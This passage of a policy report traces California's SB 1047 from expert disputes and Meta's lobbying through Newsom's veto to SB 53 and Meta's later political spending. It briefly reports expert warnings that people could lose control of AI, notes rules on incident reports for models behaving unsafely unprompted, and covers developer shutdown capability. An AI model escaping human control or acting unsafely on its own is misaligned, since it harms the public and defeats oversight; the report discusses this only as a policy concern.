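Both sides claimed expert support. Bengio wrote that "many experts in the field" considered the bill a bare minimum, while opponents could name LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI". Several had a stake in the outcome. LeCun worked for Meta, and Fortune (2024) noted that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Lovely added that World Labs' backers included Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill.

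The petitions are weak evidence of what most AI scientists thought. LeCun's signature was number 208 when the *Open Letter* had 228, and only nine of the signatories listed themselves as professors. Many were founders, investors or policy advocates, and at least four people appeared twice. Three gave Meta as their employer, and the Standard counted three Meta employees on the other side. The signers of the September letter were a more relevant group, but they were also self-selected. Lovely cited several statewide polls that found public support for the bill and stronger support among tech workers, but tech workers are a much broader group than AI researchers. None of this evidence shows that LeCun or his opponents spoke for most of the field.

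### After 2024

AI advanced quickly over the next two years, and LeCun's warning about the difficulty of the next steps now looks too pessimistic. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, co-led by Li, to study the most advanced models, according to the California State Senate. In June 2025 the group reported growing evidence that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and that people could lose control of it. This finding is more persuasive because Li had opposed SB 1047.

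Concern also spread within the industry, including at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. It would be hard to attribute their concern to inexperience, though their signatures don't prove that the danger is real.

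SB 1047 could be a poor law even if its supporters are right about the pace of AI. Faster progress makes the catastrophes described in the bill more plausible, but it also makes open models more useful. It is not evidence of whether the bill's tests would have caught a dangerous model before release.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build AI that learns how the physical world works. The company is based on his view that language models are not enough, which suggests that he was not only defending his employer when he expressed doubts about them.

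## Lobbying, passage and Newsom's veto

Meta was lobbying on SB 1047 months before Sherman wrote to Wiener. Organisations that hire lobbyists in California must report every quarter which bills they lobbied on. Meta listed SB 1047 in each of the first three quarters of 2024, according to filings collected in California Target Book's *SB 1327*, a page about a separate bill on local news. The filings do not give Meta's position on SB 1047, which was one of 29 bills it listed in the first quarter, 34 in the second and 30 in the third.

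Meta also used an outside firm, Axiom Advisors, which reported fees from Meta of $32,000 in the second quarter and $48,000 in the third. Axiom listed SB 1047 as one of six bills in its second-quarter report and one of seven in its third-quarter report, so Meta paid it at most $80,000 for work on the bill in those six months.

Between July and September, when the Assembly amended the bill and Newsom vetoed it, Meta spent nearly $366,000 on state lobbying of all kinds, according to CalMatters (2024). Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this went toward SB 1047, because California does not require companies to report their lobbying spending by bill. Companies also need not disclose which officials their lobbyists met, according to CalMatters (2025). Meta spent heavily on other issues that summer, including proposals to make large platforms pay for news. It spent far more on federal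 lobbying, a record $24.4 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025).

A company's total lobbying spending can be a misleading measure of how much it lobbied on SB 1047. Google, a leading opponent of the bill, spent $10.7 million on state lobbying in the same three months, but it paid $9.75 million of that to two associations that ran advertisements against the journalism bills. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's lobbying on SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

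### Trade associations and other AI companies

Meta's trade associations had opposed the bill in writing before Meta did. On 8 May, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other groups sent a joint letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee. SIIA (2024), a software industry association that signed the letter, published it. Meta listed five of the ten groups among its associations for 2025: the Chamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Association of National Advertisers. It probably belonged to most of them in 2024 too. Meta says it does not always agree with the groups it joins, but the letter's argument on open models was much the same as Sherman's.

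The associations argued that liability should fall on the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. They also objected to the requirement to report safety incidents, which included a model behaving unsafely without a user's request. They said that reporting such events would require a developer to monitor every later use of its model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. The legislature later limited incident reports to the original model and the derivatives that the developer controlled.

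The associations also argued in the letter that a size threshold was both too broad and too narrow, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one, and that the state should regulate high-risk applications. Both arguments reappeared in Newsom's veto message. The associations had sent a copy of the letter to the governor's legislative office.

The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had founded in December 2023 to promote open AI development, also opposed SB 1047. Its members included universities and smaller companies as well as large ones, which gave the open-source argument a broader set of advocates.

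Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier models. It kept its models' weights private, so it had much less reason than Meta to worry about modified copies. Anthropic had asked for changes and got many of them in August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic also kept its weights private, so its support is weak evidence that a company that published them could have accepted the bill.

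### The final votes and the calls for a veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, according to FastDemocracy. Early reports, including Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, gave the result as 41–9. Assembly members can add their votes after a result is announced, which probably explains the difference. The Senate approved the amended bill 30–9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, when its terms were stricter.

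The legislature did not attempt to override the veto, which would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly.

In August, before the final votes, several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their warning of "unnecessary risks for California’s economy with very little public safety benefit". In an earlier letter of her own, Lofgren had cited the models that Meta withheld from Europe as a warning. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill informed".

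Many of these lawmakers wanted Congress to act instead. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called this a pipe dream because Republicans firmly opposed federal legislation, and argued that stopping the state bill therefore meant having no law in the near term. It also noted that Google was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. The donations are a reason for suspicion, but Lofgren's argument about withheld models does not depend on who funded her campaigns.

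### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but gave four connected reasons for rejecting this bill.

Newsom first objected to the size threshold. The bill would have regulated models based on their cost and the computation used to train them, and he suggested that the state might instead assess "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The associations had made a similar complaint in May, but Meta itself did not emphasize the threshold. Sherman was concerned about what the bill would require of developers once it covered their models.

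Newsom added that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. This was a real gap, because the state could not have lowered the bill's $100 million threshold. But the danger of small models is a weak reason not to regulate large ones, and the obvious remedy is a law that covers more developers, including some that release small open models. Meta was asking for lighter duties and would have gained nothing from extending the bill's requirements to cheaper models.

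Newsom's veto message came closest to the campaign against the bill in its argument about deployment. SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and Newsom objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This resembles LeCun and Ng's demand that lawmakers regulate applications. Such a law would have suited Meta, because it would put most duties on the hospital or bank using a Llama model. But Newsom's examples fit harms such as an unfair loan decision better than the catastrophes the bill addressed, a weakness Ng's argument shared. The phrase about basic functions is also slightly misleading, since the bill required developers to assess a model as a whole and set no separate standards for its individual functions.

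Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of what the systems could do and how fast that was changing. He mentioned the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and the risk analyses he had ordered from his own agencies. This was close to Sherman's complaint about "standards that don't exist". But Newsom did not go as far as the trade associations, which had said that AI safety was a federal matter. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

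The message does not mention open source or developers' liability for modified copies, which were the centre of Meta's case. It also does not mention startups.

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations. He said it left the companies building the most powerful AI without binding rules, and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public.

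### What may have influenced Newsom

Newsom had hinted at his decision two weeks earlier at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, where he said the bill "can have a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. He singled out the open-source community as a group that might suffer. This is the best evidence that the argument about open models had some influence on him, even though he left it out of his formal reasons. It doesn't show that he got the argument from Meta, since Mozilla, Hugging Face, Ng, Li and the trade associations had all made it too.

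Some other opponents had closer documented ties to the governor than Meta did. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and Newsom confidant, and the investor Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor close to Newsom, also fought the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a report carried on the blog meetrajeshwar, also found that opponents had hired lobbying firms whose principals had ties to Newsom. Supporters had access too, and Hollywood celebrities urged him to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted a statement from Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blaming the technology industry's "enduring power and influence". These connections show that opponents could get a hearing, but not what persuaded Newsom,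 who may have believed the reasons he gave.

### From the expert group to SB 53

The expert group that Newsom set up after the veto recommended in June 2025 that developers publish more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener included these ideas in a new bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The privacy research group EPIC described it as a "pared down version" of SB 1047 in its *California tech legislation roundup*.

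| Subject | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Developer must write and follow one | Developer must write, publish and follow one |
| Release | Not allowed if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
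| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Modified copies | Original developer responsible for most of them | No equivalent rule |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

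The most important change for an open-weight developer is that SB 53 drops the rule on derivatives. SB 53 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so Meta would have to issue a report when it released a covered Llama model, and its safety plan would have to explain how it assessed catastrophic risks. But if somebody later removed the safeguards and used the model in an attack, SB 53 would not penalise Meta for the attack itself. The state could fine Meta for ignoring its own published plan, making false statements about the risks or failing to report an incident it had discovered. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, as they could in 2024.

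SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also casts some doubt on how much the size threshold had mattered to the veto. It had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, did not cover small models and had no test based on deployment. It differed from SB 1047 mainly in what it required of developers. This suggests that Newsom objected more to the burden of SB 1047 than he made clear in his veto message, although when he signed SB 53 he also had the expert report, which gave him some of the evidence he had asked for.

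Meta also lobbied against this lighter bill, SB 53, earlier in 2025, according to TechBriefly's *Meta launches super PAC to back pro-AI candidates* (2025), though after Newsom signed it a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. SB 53 created no liability for modified copies, so fear of that liability can't explain the lobbying. Meta may have disliked the disclosure rules, or having separate rules in each state, which its trade associations had complained about in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

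### Meta's spending in 2025 and 2026

While the legislature was still considering SB 53, Meta began preparing for the next elections. In July 2025 it put $20 million into a new California political committee, which it announced in August as Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The first four initials spell "Meta". Meta said it would support candidates of either party who favoured AI development. It also said that "Sacramento’s regulatory environment could stifle innovation", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

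That contribution was the largest part of the nearly $30 million that Meta spent on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Another $5 million went to California Leads, a committee to which Google gave the same amount. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on state lobbying, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010, including the year of SB 1047. OpenAI spent a little over $155,000 on state lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic a little over $200,000. Meta also gave $1.245 million to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom. Newsom's spokesperson said such donations do not influence his decisions.

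According to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), Meta had put $65 million into its California committee and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, by February 2026. The company presented both as a response to a flood of burdensome state AI bills. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) found that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups spending on California's legislative races. These groups can spend without limit, while an individual can give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election.

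California Leads spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. After the November election, Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology-backed groups had won. In one Assembly district, outside groups spent $9.2 million before the June primary attacking Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and promoting Mark Pulido, a city councilmember. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño had led Pulido in her campaign's polling and blamed the spending for her defeat.

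Frontier AI was only one of the issues at stake. By March 2026 the legislature was considering more than 50 AI bills, and technology companies were also trying to shape rules for data centres. Meta's spending is therefore evidence of a broad effort against state regulation, and liability for open models was at most part of that effort.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as of December 2026, is still California's main law on frontier developers. Meta, with revenue of $201 billion in 2025, easily meets the law's financial test, so the full set of duties applies to any model it trains with more than 10^26 operations. The state can punish a developer that breaks its published safety plan, but SB 53 does not let the state block a model's release on the grounds that the risk is unreasonable.
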